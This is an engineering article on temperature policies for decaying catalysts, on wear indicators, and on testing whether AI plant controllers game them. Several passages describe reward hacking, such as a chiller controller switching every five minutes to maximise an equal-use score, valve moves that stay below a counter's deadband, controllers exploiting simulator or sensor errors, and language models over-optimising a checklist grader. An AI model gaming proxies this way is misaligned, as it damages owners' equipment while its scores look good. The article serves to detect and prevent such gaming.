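In the 1960s, chemical engineers worked out how to choose a reactor's temperature over time when its catalyst decays. Szepe derived optimal policies in 1966 and published further work on the problem with Octave Levenspiel. Chou, Ray and Aris proposed simple policies in 1967, but according to Thérien, Ogunye and Ray showed a year later that these were not optimal.

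Crowe (1970), in *Optimization of reactors with catalyst decay I*, asked which temperatures produce the most in a fixed time, in a tubular reactor with the same temperature throughout. He considered a single irreversible reaction, with decay that depended on temperature and activity but not on the composition of the fluid. The answer depends on the ratio of the two activation energies:

p = E(reaction) / E(decay)

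If p is below 1, a rise in temperature speeds up decay more than it speeds up the reaction. The best policy then typically starts cool and raises the temperature just enough to hold conversion (the share of the feed that reacts) constant. Once the temperature reaches its upper limit, it stays there until the end of the run.

The example, where p is 0.5, shows why steady output is best. Let r be the monthly output rate, with r = 1 for fresh catalyst at 650 K. Because the decay rate rises with the square of the reaction rate constant, the two rate laws combine to give

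d(a²)/dt = −0.1 × r²

Doubling output for a month makes a² fall four times as fast during that month, so spreading a given amount of production evenly over the run uses the least activity. But leftover activity has no value once the owner discards the catalyst, so near the end of the run it makes sense to operate at the temperature limit and use up what remains.

If the temperature limit is 680 K and the run lasts 24 months, the best policy starts at 632 K and holds output at 66% of the level that fresh catalyst would give at 650 K. The temperature reaches 648 K after a year and 680 K after about 20 months, where it stays for the rest of the run.

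An AI controller that plans only hours ahead would do the opposite. Over one day, the extra decay at 660 K reduces output by about 0.05%, while the higher temperature raises it by 25%. If the objective rewards only output, the controller raises the temperature to the limit on the first day.

| Temperature policy | Output in first 3 months, against 650 K | Output in 24 months, against 650 K |
|---|---|---|
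| Hold at 660 K | +20% | −3% |
| Hold at the 680 K limit | +59% | −26% |
| Start at 632 K and rise to 680 K | −29% | +8% |

In a three-month trial, these policies would rank in the reverse of their two-year order, and an owner would probably stop the best two-year policy within weeks. The 650 K baseline is also hard to beat because it is within about a degree of the best constant temperature for a 24-month run.

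Thérien allowed the temperature to vary along the reactor as well as over time. In his calculations for a hypothetical reactor with p = 0.5, the best policy produced about 3% to 6% more than the best constant temperature. The gains were smaller when decay followed the law with m = 2.

If p is above 1, heat speeds up the reaction more than it speeds up the decay, and holding conversion constant is no longer the best policy. If the reactant concentration is constant, the reactor should run at its upper temperature limit throughout. A short-horizon controller that optimizes only energy or output would then set the right temperature by coincidence. An owner therefore needs estimates of both activation energies before deciding that running hotter is a mistake.

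### Exceptions to the rising temperature

The classical result covers one irreversible reaction. If the reaction is reversible and gives off heat, a higher temperature lowers the maximum possible conversion. Drouin (1969), in *Computational Study of the Optimization of a Catalytic Reactor*, found that the best policy for such a reaction need not end at the upper temperature limit, although the best policy for a reversible reaction that absorbs heat still must.

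Unwanted products can also change the best temperatures for a run. In *Optimization of a Tubular Reactor for Parallel Reactions with Catalyst Decay*, Rowbottom (1970) studied a reactant that could form either a valuable product or a by-product. If the by-product's reaction has the higher activation energy, heating favours the by-product, and the best run may end at the upper temperature limit, the lower limit or somewhere in between.

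Sometimes the temperature should fall during a run. In *Optimal Inlet Temperature Profile Strategies for Decaying Fixed Bed Reactor*, Ghodasara and Smith simulated a five-hour run that turned methanol into olefins, which are raw materials for plastics. At constant temperatures, olefins averaged 15.2% of the product in a cooler run and 15.5% in a hotter one. An optimised falling temperature raised the average to 19.9%. When they required the temperature never to fall, the optimiser held it constant, and the average was 15.4%.

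Ghodasara and Smith explain the falling profile by decay being more sensitive to temperature than the reaction is. In Crowe's problem, the same condition favours a rising temperature. The difference probably arises because, in Ghodasara and Smith's model, olefins can react further to form gasoline, and the decay rate depends on the fluid's composition as well as on temperature.

Some of the gain may also depend on extrapolating the kinetic model. The model was judged adequate between 575 and 650 K, but the chart of the optimised temperature has a scale from 620 to 710 K. A controller trained in a simulator can exploit the simulator's errors outside the range of its data, so the owner should check whether the recommended temperatures lie inside that range.

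### How constant conversion hides lost activity

Many plants already raise the temperature to hold conversion constant, because the equipment downstream works best with a steady product. Output then says almost nothing about the catalyst. The lost activity appears in the temperature needed to maintain that output, which for small changes rises at

dT/dt = k_d × R_g × T²/E

where E is the activation energy of the reaction.

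If the baseline controller in the example holds output at its initial level, the temperature rises by about 2.2 K in the first month. Decay then speeds up as the reactor gets hotter. After six months the temperature is 671 K and is rising by nearly 6 K a month. Activity has fallen to 0.63, but the plant still makes as much product as on the first day. The temperature reaches the 680 K limit after 7.3 months.

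An AI controller that starts at 660 K and holds output 25% higher reaches the limit after 3.7 months. A three-month trial would show a steady 25% gain, although the plant would make 37% less product before reaching the limit. The temperature record would clearly show the problem, with a rise of 15 K in three months compared with 8 K under the baseline controller.

Changes in throughput and feed also affect the temperature, so engineers correct for them before measuring its slope. For a reaction whose rate is proportional to the reactant concentration, the throughput correction is approximately

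T_norm = T + (R_g × T²/E) × ln(F_ref/F)

where F is the actual feed rate and F_ref is a fixed reference rate. At 650 K in the example, cutting the feed by 10% lowers the temperature needed by 4.6 K, enough to hide about two months of the baseline's early decay. A controller that reduces throughput could therefore seem to be preserving the catalyst. Corrections for feed quality and product specification usually come from a model fitted to the plant's records.

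Oil & Gas Journal's *Model for naphtha reforming catalyst tested* shows the effect of this correction on operating data from three plants. Reforming turns naphtha, a light oil, into a high-octane ingredient for petrol. In one plant, the actual inlet temperature fell between days 100 and 150 because the feed had become easier to process and the octane target had dropped. The normalised temperature rose throughout, showing that the catalyst was still losing activity. The article uses a normalised temperature of 980 °F (527 °C) as the point at which to regenerate or replace the catalyst.

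Engineers use a similar measure for hydrotreaters, which remove sulphur from oil. Digital Refining's *steady state simulator to monitor treater performance* recommends plotting the normalised average temperature of the catalyst bed against barrels of feed processed per pound of catalyst. In ideal operation at constant severity, the points form a straight line whose slope is the decay rate. Using barrels instead of days prevents a month in which the unit processed more feed from looking like unusually fast decay.

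How temperatures are averaged also affects the estimate. Suppose half of a bed is at 640 K and half at 680 K. The simple average is 660 K, but the bed reacts as fast as one at a uniform 664 K because the hot half contributes more. Oil & Gas Journal's *Kinetic EIT is best method for determining catalyst bed temperatures* describes how the oil company Syncrude Canada compared averaging methods on its own plant data. Weighting the average by reaction rate gave different estimates of initial activity and decay rate than conventional methods did. If an AI controller changes how heat is spread through the bed, a simple average could make that change look like decay or recovery.

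### Decay rates in plants and in learned models

According to PTQ's *Q4 2025 Issue* (2025), the temperature needed in some commercial hydrotreating units has risen by more than 1 °C a month, fast enough to shorten a run by several months. With the example's activation energy at 650 K, a rise of 1 °C a month means activity is falling by about 2.3% a month.

A trial can measure a decay rate like that only if it runs long enough. Suppose the slope is 1.0 °C a month under the baseline controller and 1.6 under the AI controller, and normalised daily temperatures scatter by 1 °C. With 30 days of data for each controller, the difference between the slopes has a standard error of 0.9 °C a month, which is larger than the difference of 0.6. With 90 days each, the standard error falls to 0.17. These figures assume that daily errors are independent, but a new crude oil can shift the readings for weeks,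 so a real trial may need longer.

Recent work uses machine learning to make the correction. PTQ's *Q2 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a model that learns from plant history how the average bed temperature depends on throughput, feed density, inlet pressure and the hydrogen-to-oil ratio. Its developers compared the prediction errors of five methods, from linear regression to neural networks. They combined the learned model with a conventional kinetic model to estimate the decay rate and the catalyst's remaining life. Periodic retraining accounts for new feeds, and a dashboard shows the estimated remaining life each day.

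This kind of forecast could help an owner judge a trial, but historical data can make it inaccurate. When operators have always raised the temperature to hold conversion constant, the records show hotter reactors producing the same output as cooler ones. In a model that doesn't account for activity, temperature may then appear to have little effect. The records also contain few examples of a hot reactor with fresh catalyst, which is the condition a short-horizon controller would create. Deliberately changing the temperature by a few degrees at several catalyst ages would help separate the effects of temperature and activity.

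A controller can also include catalyst decay in its planning model. In simulations of a fixed-bed reactor, predictive control worked better when its model included deactivation. Modeling decay helps only if the planning horizon is long enough or the objective assigns a value to the activity left at the end of each planning period.

### When faster decay pays

Catalyst replacement and the related shutdowns cost industry tens of billions of dollars a year, according to Bartholomew and Argyle (2015) in *Advances in Catalyst Deactivation and Regeneration*. But the longest catalyst life isn't always the most profitable. If the plant in the example must shut down for an inspection after 12 months, running at 660 K produces 8% more than running at 650 K. The hotter run leaves the catalyst less active, but this costs the owner nothing because the plant will replace the catalyst during the shutdown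 anyway.

The same ten-degree increase does more harm early in a run than near its end. If the shutdown is fixed at month 24, running at 660 K for only the last three months raises output in those months by 20%, with no later loss. Running at 660 K for only the first three months adds the equivalent of 0.56 months of fresh-catalyst output, but the lost activity then reduces output over the rest of the run by the equivalent of 0.91 months. Early hot running therefore pays only if the product is worth at least 63% more in those three months than it will be later, before any discounting of future income.

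When the owner can choose when to renew the catalyst, the calculation must include the cost of renewal. *Optimal Temperature and Catalyst Renewal Policies* addresses how to choose both the temperature and the length of the run to maximise average profit after the costs of regeneration and fresh catalyst. In the example, each controller should stop when its monthly output has fallen to its monthly average for the whole run, with the cost of renewal subtracted from the run's total output. The table expresses that cost in months of output from fresh catalyst at 650 K and ignores time off line.

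| Cost of restoring the catalyst | Best run at 650 K | Best run at 660 K | Average net output at 660 K, against 650 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of output | 7.1 months | 5.2 months | +19% |
| 4 months of output | 16.5 months | 12.3 months | +9% |
| 8 months of output | 27.5 months | 21.5 months | −8% |

Whether running hotter pays can therefore depend on what caused the decay. If coke caused most of the lost activity and a cheap burn restores it, the first row may apply. If the metal has sintered and the owner has to buy a new charge, the cost may be closer to the last row. A lasting rise in product prices can also make running hotter pay. For example, if the price doubled while the catalyst's cost stayed the same, a charge that had cost eight months of output would cost only four, which is low enough for running hotter to pay.

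These calculations cover only the catalyst. Ten extra degrees can also halve the creep life of hot steel, as in the earlier steam-pipe example, and the owner has to account for that damage separately. The shutdown date also has to be firm. If an owner chose 660 K for a 12-month run and the shutdown slipped to month 24, the 8% gain would become a 3% loss.

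## Choosing wear indicators and testing whether the controller can game them

Most damage is too small to measure during a trial, so owners use wear indicators, such as a count of starts, as proxies. If a plant keeps running under the same rules, an indicator that tracked damage in the past will probably keep doing so. But an AI controller searches for new ways to run the plant. If its objective or operating limits include the indicator, the controller may find ways to improve the indicator without reducing the damage, or even while increasing it. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, or gaming.

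### Four tests for a wear indicator

A good wear indicator lies on the causal path to the damage, responds within the trial, is accurate enough to tell the two controllers apart, and is hard for a controller to improve while damage grows.

Running hours often fail the causal test. Suppose a baseline controller runs a compressor in one 16-hour block a day, while the AI controller runs it in four 3-hour blocks (illustrative figures). Running hours fall by 25% and starts quadruple. If starts cause cracks, running hours predicted cracking well in the old records only because each start came with about 16 hours of running.

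Vibration often responds to wear too late. A bearing's vibration barely changes until a defect forms on its surface, which may be near the end of the bearing's life.

A reasonable rule for accuracy is that the expected difference between the controllers should be at least twice the error in measuring it. In the earlier 90-day corrosion example, a fixed ultrasonic sensor meets this rule but a hand-held gauge does not.

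No indicator passes the last test completely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward is hackable if optimising it can make the true result worse. By that definition, most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. An owner therefore has to find out how each indicator can fail and how easily a controller could discover the failure.

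### Stress and condition

Stress indicators, such as starts or metal temperature, describe what a machine is undergoing now and help estimate how fast damage is accumulating. Condition indicators, such as wall thickness, describe the machine's current state and help estimate how much damage it has accumulated so far.

Stress indicators respond immediately, so an engineer can assign each hour's stress to the controller that was running, even if the controllers alternate daily. But the resulting damage estimates are only as accurate as the model that links stress to damage. Condition indicators can detect damage from causes that nobody modelled, but they change slowly and combine the effects of both controllers with everything that happened to the equipment before the trial.

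| Indicator | Type | Response in a 90-day trial | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | Stress | Immediate | Ignores the size and speed of each temperature swing |
| Running hours | Stress | Immediate | Ignores starts, load and temperature |
| Valve travel and reversals | Stress | Immediate | Counter may ignore small movements |
| Vibration | Mostly condition | Often none until a defect forms | Changes with speed and load |
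| Metal particles in oil | Condition | Weeks to months | Falls after an oil change or top-up |
| Fouling resistance, pressure drop | Condition | Often months | Needs correcting for flow; resets after cleaning |
| Wall thickness | Condition | Rarely detectable with a hand-held gauge | Misses pits and cracks between measured spots |
| Corrosion probe | Condition of test metal | Days to weeks | Steel or location may differ from the pipe's weakest point |
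| Catalyst activity | Condition | Weeks to months, sooner for fast decay | Needs correcting for temperature, throughput and feed |

It is best to use one indicator of each type for each kind of damage. If the corrosion model predicts equal corrosion under both controllers from the process log, but a probe thins twice as fast under the AI controller, the model is probably missing something.

Valve travel and reversals need separate counts. One full stroke covers the same distance as a hundred movements of 1%, but the small movements may involve a hundred changes of direction. Emerson's *DVC6200 BULLETIN 002* describes a control valve positioner with an alert for each. One detects frequent cycling caused by poor tuning or dither (rapid small movements). The other triggers when total travel passes a set limit associated with wear of the packing, the seal around the valve's stem.

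Interpreting oil samples requires a record of how much oil the operators added. If iron in 200 kg of oil rises from 10 to 14 parts per million, the machine has shed at least 0.8 grams of iron. Replacing a fifth of that oil with clean oil would then lower the reading to 11.2 parts per million without any change in wear (illustrative figures).

Gas-turbine owners have to decide how to combine starts with running hours. According to PJM (2012), which runs the power grid in part of the eastern United States, GE counts them separately and schedules maintenance when either count reaches its limit. Some other manufacturers convert each start into equivalent running hours. The Texas grid operator used starting factors of 5 for turbines derived from aircraft engines and 10 for industrial ones to calculate maintenance costs.

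Counting operating hours and starts separately can hide a large increase in starts. Suppose a turbine runs 8,000 hours a year and is due for maintenance after 24,000 hours or 1,200 starts, whichever comes first (illustrative limits). An AI controller could raise its starts from 40 to 400 a year, and maintenance would still fall due after three years. If each start counted as ten hours toward the 24,000-hour limit, the same increase would bring maintenance forward from 2.9 years to 2. Combined Cycle Journal's *Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours* describes GE's "factored" counts, which adjust for fast starts, fuel and peak-load operation. Even with these adjustments, an owner who looks only at the next maintenance date could miss a tenfold rise in ordinary starts.

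### How equal running time led to rapid switching

In *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022) showed how an indicator meant to spread wear can encourage more of it. They simulated a plant with two chillers, though one was enough to cool the building. Every five minutes, a controller could switch either chiller on or off and change its water temperature.

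They wanted the chillers to take turns of a few hours each. The objective rewarded low power use and equal running time, and it penalised temperatures outside the limits and any moment when the number of running chillers wasn't one. They measured equal use by normalised entropy:

h = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is chiller i's share of the total running time and n is the number of chillers. If only one chiller has run, h is 0. If both have run equally, h is 1.

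A controller trained with DMPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, earned the highest score by switching chillers every five minutes. At that rate, each chiller would start 72 times in a 12-hour test.

The weights in the objective explain why. The reward for equal use was 30h⁵ at every step, so a controller that alternated chillers every five minutes could earn the full 30 points after ten minutes. If it ran one chiller for the first four hours, it would earn no reward for equal use over those 48 steps and give up almost 1,440 points. The reward for low power use was at most 4 points a step, or 576 over the whole test.

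Wong and colleagues also built a two-level controller. The upper level chose which chillers ran, and the lower level then adjusted the water temperature for between five minutes and four hours. This controller ran each chiller for hours at a time. Over 20 tests, it used 10% less energy than the DMPO controller and 17% less than the researchers' own rule-based baseline. Part of the saving came from avoiding the extra energy a chiller needs to start.

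These two percentages imply that the DMPO controller used about 8% less energy than the baseline. It would have looked like an improvement in a trial that checked only energy use and whether running hours were equal.

The researchers also tried penalising frequent switching directly, but the controllers struggled to learn any useful behaviour. A version that could switch chillers only once an hour sometimes turned both off to save energy and let the building get too warm. Two other algorithms never learned to alternate the chillers.

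The two-level controller could also have switched every five minutes, and the objective would probably have given it a higher score for doing so. It switched less often because of how it learned, so longer training or a stronger optimiser might have led it to switch rapidly. The comparison also wasn't neutral, because the researchers had chosen weights that encouraged the DMPO controller to switch and then used them for every other controller.

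All of this happened in simulation, and the tests lasted only 12 hours and neither measured nor modelled damage. Rapid switching would almost certainly be bad for a real chiller, but the experiment can't show how bad. The metal may barely cool in five minutes, which would make each thermal cycle small, but each start would still put an electrical and mechanical load on the motor.

One possible fix is to equalise estimated damage instead of running time. *Active management of battery degradation in wireless sensor network* (2025) does this by rewarding a controller for keeping the batteries in a network at similar levels of degradation. But two chillers with damage of 0.5 each are more equal than two with damage of 0.2 and 0.3, even though both are more damaged, so the owner should also track the total damage and the most damaged machine.

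### Damage below the counting threshold

No replication of the chiller experiment appears to have been published. The closest later work is also mostly in simulation, which is typical of the field. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of studies of reinforcement learning for building control tested it in real buildings.

In the heat-pump simulation described earlier, one controller had no compressor starts, but this result depends on what counted as "off". Ahmed and colleagues treated the compressor as running whenever its command exceeded 0.1% of full capacity, a threshold they call permissive. The command averaged only 9.8% in the typical heating period, and they put the lowest stable output of a real variable-speed compressor at 10% to 20%. A real compressor would often have had to switch off or produce more heat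 than the controller requested. The baseline also used a different rule, which counted the compressor as on when it drew more than 50 watts.

A switching allowance can also leave wear unpenalised. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) gives each fixed-speed air compressor an hourly allowance based on the manufacturer's limit and penalises only the switching above it. If the allowance were six starts an hour, for example, a compressor could start 144 times a day without penalty. Hourly limits are often set to stop motors overheating, so staying within them doesn't guarantee that a compressor will last long.

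Valve counters can miss small movements. The manual for one of Emerson's valve positioners lists a deadband for accumulated travel, and movement within that band doesn't add to the total. Suppose the deadband is 1% of the valve's range and the controller moves the valve by 0.8% every ten seconds, alternating up and down. The valve would travel 69 full strokes a day, but the counter could stay at zero. Engineers can check for this by logging the valve's position every second or so and recounting the travel with several deadbands. If the ranking of the two controllers depends on the deadband, no single count is safe to use alone.

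The weight given to each movement also matters. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) considers two penalties on changes in a controller's settings, both intended to reduce wear on valves, dampers and variable-speed equipment. One is proportional to the size of the change. The other is log(1 + change), which allows occasional large moves and helps stabilise early training.

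With settings scaled from 0 to 1, the logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for one full swing there and back and 1.91 for ten swings of one-tenth the size. If the setting controls a metal part's temperature and fatigue follows the earlier power law with m = 5, the ten small swings do only one ten-thousandth as much damage as the full swing. The proportional penalty is the same for both patterns, which is reasonable for a seal that wears in proportion to the distance moved but wrong for thermal fatigue.

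### Damage in another machine and errors in sensors

An indicator that combines several machines can hide damage to one of them. Åstrand and colleagues based their wind-farm load limit on the highest baseline load on any turbine. Suppose, for illustration, that the highest baseline load is 100, the limit allows 10% more, and another turbine's baseline load is 60. The second turbine's load could rise to 110 without a penalty. With a fatigue exponent of m = 10, its blades would then accumulate fatigue damage more than 400 times as fast as at baseline.

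A controller can increase total damage without increasing the sum of the loads. The penalty in *WFCRL* increases with the sum of loads on all the turbine blades. If two turbines each have a fatigue load of 100 and a controller changes these to 120 and 80, the sum is unchanged, but total damage roughly triples with a fatigue exponent of m = 10. Owners should therefore calculate damage for each machine before combining the results, and include every machine whose load the controller can change. In the 2021 chiller trials, for example, colder tower water shifted work from the chillers to the towers.

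Sensor errors can cause unintended wear that the indicator misses. If a steam pipe's temperature sensor reads low, as in the earlier creep example, a controller that runs the pipe up to its temperature limit will exceed that limit. The creep estimate will look normal because it relies on the same sensor.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a more extreme case, in which a simulated walking robot had a faulty sensor that increased its reward when the robot moved fast with high contact forces. A standard learning algorithm trained with this fault did worse at the real task than one trained without it. The researchers added the fault deliberately, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but not how common it is.

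A controller's own records also need checking. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a learned valve controller for hotels that has so far logged recommendations without moving any valves. At one point, 78 of 104 units were labelled "active" although the software was withholding their commands. Tests caught the error before it reached production. One of the team's design rules is to "verify with an instrument the system cannot touch". For a compressor, that could mean counting starts with a separate current sensor on the motor.

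### Testing against a held-out damage model

An owner can look for these failures before the trial by using two measures of damage. The controller trains against the wear indicator in simulation. Engineers then score the resulting strategies with a separate damage model, which they have kept out of the training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the controller to improve the indicator as far as it can, and save versions along the way. Give the indicator more weight than it would have in the real plant.
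2. Run every saved version through the same simulated weather, loads and faults. Calculate damage from the full record for each machine.
3. Inspect the strategies that improve the indicator but increase the modelled damage. Look at the actual switching, temperatures and valve positions as well as the totals.
4. Correct the indicator and repeat the test. Keep another damage model in reserve, since the first is no longer independent once engineers have used it to redesign the indicator.

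Training one controller without any wear indicator also helps to check that the damage model can detect a harmful strategy. In *A Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning Approach for Degradation-Aware Long-Term Charging Optimization in Batteries* (2025), a controller without information about battery degradation kept raising the charging rate. A useful battery damage model would rate this strategy as harmful.

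The first step needs long training because gaming may appear late. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes language models trained to answer medical questions against a checklist and also graded with a separate "gold" score that the training didn't use. Both scores rose at first, but at about step 240 the gold score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the checklist score kept rising to 72%. A comparison at step 200 would have missed the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes earlier work that used the gap between these two kinds of score to measure this kind of over-optimisation.

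A recent battery simulation is close to this kind of test. Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026), in *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, studied pairs of batteries that charge and discharge to help balance a power grid. Deep cycles do more damage than shallow ones, but rainflow counting needs the full charging record, so they trained a controller on a simpler indicator, calculated at each step from how far the charge had moved since its last turning point. Afterwards they estimated the damage with rainflow counting.

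They also tested two simple policies. One shared the work according to battery size, and the other always took the action with the best immediate indicator score. On an artificial grid signal, the second policy scored better on the indicator than the first for all nine pairs of battery sizes but did more total damage in seven of them. For two batteries of 10 units each, its indicator score was 6% better, but it did 57% more damage. The learned controller had the best indicator score in all nine cases and did the least damage in eight, but in the other it did more damage than either simple policy.

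On a recorded grid signal, the two measures mostly agreed, and the policy that followed the indicator did less damage than the size-based policy for all eleven pairs. An indicator can therefore work well under one pattern of demand and fail under another, so engineers should repeat the test with several demand patterns.

The simulator has to respond correctly to the controller's actions. Ali and colleagues first built a simulator that looked up similar moments in a hotel's records, where valves were often open when rooms were hot because the old controller had opened them to cool the rooms. On some units, the simulator reproduced this correlation instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. On 26 of 45 units, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions. Before the test, engineers can change one setting at a time and check that the simulated plant responds as physics predicts.

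### When both models are wrong

The indicator and the damage model may share an error, which the controller can then exploit without making the two disagree.

Suppose a controller chooses among 100,000 strategies that all do the same damage, and the indicator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5%. The strategy with the lowest estimate will typically appear about 22% less damaging than it is, because choosing the lowest estimate also selects the most favourable error. Real strategies resemble one another, so the bias would usually be smaller.

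If the damage model's errors are the same size as the indicator's but unrelated to them, its estimate for the chosen strategy will be correct on average, and the gap will be the full 22%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, its estimate will also be too low, by about 11%, and the gap will shrink to 11%. If the errors are identical, there will be no gap.

Using more models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews research on language models that combined several learned scoring models. Combinations of scoring models with separate initial training held up better than combinations of models that differed only in their final training, but all the models in a combination still shared some failures. Damage models fitted to the same inspection records could also share mistakes.

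The battery study has this limitation too, since its indicator and its damage model are both based only on charging cycles. A controller that kept the cycles shallow but let the batteries get hot could score well on both. *Deep reinforcement learning-based joint real-time energy scheduling for green buildings* (2025) warns that basing ageing costs on cycle count alone, without factors such as ageing over time, causes significant errors.

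Gas-turbine owners may already have two models to compare. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, designed a tool that uses both GE's formulas and EPRI's own algorithms to estimate the remaining life of hot turbine parts. The tool draws on the engine's recorded operating history, so an error in that record could affect both estimates.

Engineers can make a shared error less likely by basing the two models on different physics, data and sensors. They can also vary uncertain constants, such as the fatigue exponent m, and check whether the ranking of strategies changes. Some errors will remain, so a strategy that passes in simulation still needs to be checked on real equipment with a condition measurement that neither model uses as an input, such as a probe reading or an oil sample.

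## Deciding whether equipment health belongs in the objective

An owner who can estimate damage still has to decide how the AI controller should account for it. The table compares five choices. K is the cost of overhauling or replacing a part, and ΔD is the damage added in one step, as a fraction of the part's life.

| Choice | What the controller does | What the owner needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
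| Leave health out | Minimises Σ energy cost | Operators who watch the equipment and can override the controller | Damage grows before anyone notices |
| Operating limits | Minimises Σ energy cost while each wear indicator ≤ its limit | A defensible limit for each indicator | Runs at the limit all the time |
| Damage price | Minimises Σ (energy cost + K × ΔD) | K and a damage model | A wrong price reverses decisions; the controller exploits errors in the model |
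| Visible health | Chooses settings from the usual readings plus estimated D or remaining useful life | A health estimate for each machine | Adapts to damage without preventing it |
| Damage budget | Minimises Σ energy cost while Σ ΔD for the month ≤ B | A damage model, an overhaul date and regular inspections | Spends the budget too early, or spends it only because it is there |

Leaving equipment health out of the objective is reasonable when damage shows quickly and costs little to undo, as with a filter that operators check every day, but it works badly for slow damage. A controller with 5-minute steps makes 288 decisions a day, and operators watch much the same gauges that the controller uses. If a crack or a thinning wall doesn't show on those gauges, the operators have no reason to intervene.

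### Why a late penalty is not enough

Adding health to the objective through a large penalty for equipment failure rarely works, because most learned controllers give little weight to penalties far in the future. Reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1, so a penalty n steps from now is multiplied by γⁿ. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter.

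With a discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, or 8.3 hours if each step lasts 5 minutes. A $300,000 overhaul due in a day is discounted to about $16,600, and one due in a week to a twentieth of a cent. Five years is 525,600 steps, so an overhaul due then is discounted to practically zero.

Designers choose lower discount factors than interest rates would justify, mainly because lower factors make training easier. At 5% interest a year, a $300,000 bill due in five years is worth about $235,000 today, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9999995 per step if a step lasts 5 minutes. Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a factor of 0.97 and simulated 100 steps ahead, although their test problem includes fatigue. That factor gives an effective horizon of about 33 steps, or less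 than three hours at the same step length.

Some controllers instead use a fixed look-ahead, which excludes any later costs. Luo and colleagues chose this approach for the chiller trials partly because facility managers find it easier to understand than discounting.

Raising the discount factor solves only part of the problem. To learn that starts cause failures, the controller would still have to connect a breakdown with thousands of starts over several years, while weather and demand changed the energy bill far more than any single start did. A controller that learns from plant records also can't learn the penalty for a breakdown if nothing broke during the 90 days those records cover.

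### Charging for damage when it happens

The alternative is to charge for damage in the step that causes it:

reward = −energy cost − K × (D after the step − D before the step)

D rises from 0 to 1 over the part's life, so the charges add up to K, the amount the owner eventually pays. Each charge falls within the controller's horizon, however short.

Suppose a compressor needs a $300,000 overhaul every 20,000 starts (illustrative figures). Each start then adds $15 in overhaul costs. If a shutdown would save $8 of electricity but require a restart, the controller leaves the compressor running. If the compressor can actually make 40,000 starts between overhauls, each start adds only $7.50, and the same shutdown saves 50 cents overall. The decision reverses at 37,500 starts between overhauls, where the overhaul cost per start equals the $8 saved.

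Damage models are often wrong by a factor of two, so this kind of reversal is a realistic risk. But the error only affects decisions about shutdowns that save between $7.50 and $15. At either price, the controller would reject a shutdown that saves $3 and accept one that saves $40. An owner can count how many of the available shutdowns have savings between the two prices. If few do, a better damage model would change little.

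The price per start should reflect what an extra start adds to the owner's future costs, which may differ from the average cost per start. Suppose the manufacturer requires the same overhaul after ten years even if the compressor has made fewer than 20,000 starts. A compressor that starts four times a day would reach that date after 14,600 starts, with 5,400 unused. It could start up to about 5.5 times a day without bringing the overhaul forward. Charging $15 per start would make the controller reject extra starts that save less than $15, even though they would add nothing to the owner's overhaul costs.

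K should include lost production as well as parts and labour. If the bill is years away, the owner can discount it at a normal interest rate. At 5% a year, a $15 share of a bill due in five years is worth $11.75 today, which is still enough to rule out the $8 shutdown.

### Ageing costs in battery trading

Damage pricing is most developed for batteries, because an owner can compare the wear from each cycle with what that cycle earns. A grid battery earns money by storing cheap electricity and selling it when prices rise, or by helping to balance the grid, but each cycle uses up some of its capacity. Owners usually retire these batteries at 65% to 80% of their original capacity, according to *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* (2026). They typically pay for a replacement only then, as *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* (2025)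 points out, so a trading program that ignores ageing counts the revenue from each cycle but not the cost of the wear.

A warranty can supply a simple price. *Averaging favors MPC* (2025), a study of home batteries, uses a €4,000 battery that its maker guarantees will keep more than 60% of its usable energy until it has discharged 42,690 kilowatt-hours. The study assumes that the owner can then sell it for €400:

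(€4,000 − €400) / 42,690 kWh = €0.084 per kWh

If electricity costs €0.20 at night and €0.26 in the evening (illustrative prices), storing it at night for the evening saves 6 cents, but the wear on the storage equipment costs more than that.

Over the study's five simulated months, the battery discharges less than 1,400 kilowatt-hours, about 3% of the guaranteed total. That is too little to reduce its capacity noticeably, so the simulation holds capacity constant. At the study's price for wear, this use still costs up to €118, which a comparison of electricity bills would leave out.

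A flat price per kilowatt-hour ignores the depth of each cycle. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) uses rainflow counting instead and takes the damage from a cycle of depth δ to be

a × δ^b

with b greater than 1. One cycle that uses 50% of the battery's capacity then does 2^(b−1) times as much damage as two cycles of 25%, although both patterns discharge the same energy and would cost the same at a flat price. If b is 2, for example, the deep cycle does twice the damage. The method converts damage into money through the battery's replacement cost, so nobody has to choose a weight for ageing relative to trading income.

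Replacement cost isn't always the right price for wear, however. *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization* argues that the cost of wear is the future revenue it will prevent the battery from earning. That revenue depends on electricity prices and battery ageing years ahead, which are hard to predict. If price swings are likely to shrink, for instance, the owner should use the battery harder now.

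Batteries also age when idle, which further lowers the value of limiting their use. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) accounts for this in a method for bidding in electricity markets. Suppose a battery loses 2% of its original capacity each year without use, and the owner will retire it at 80% (illustrative figures). It will last at most ten years even if it never trades, so some of the life that a cautious controller saves will be lost to idle aging.

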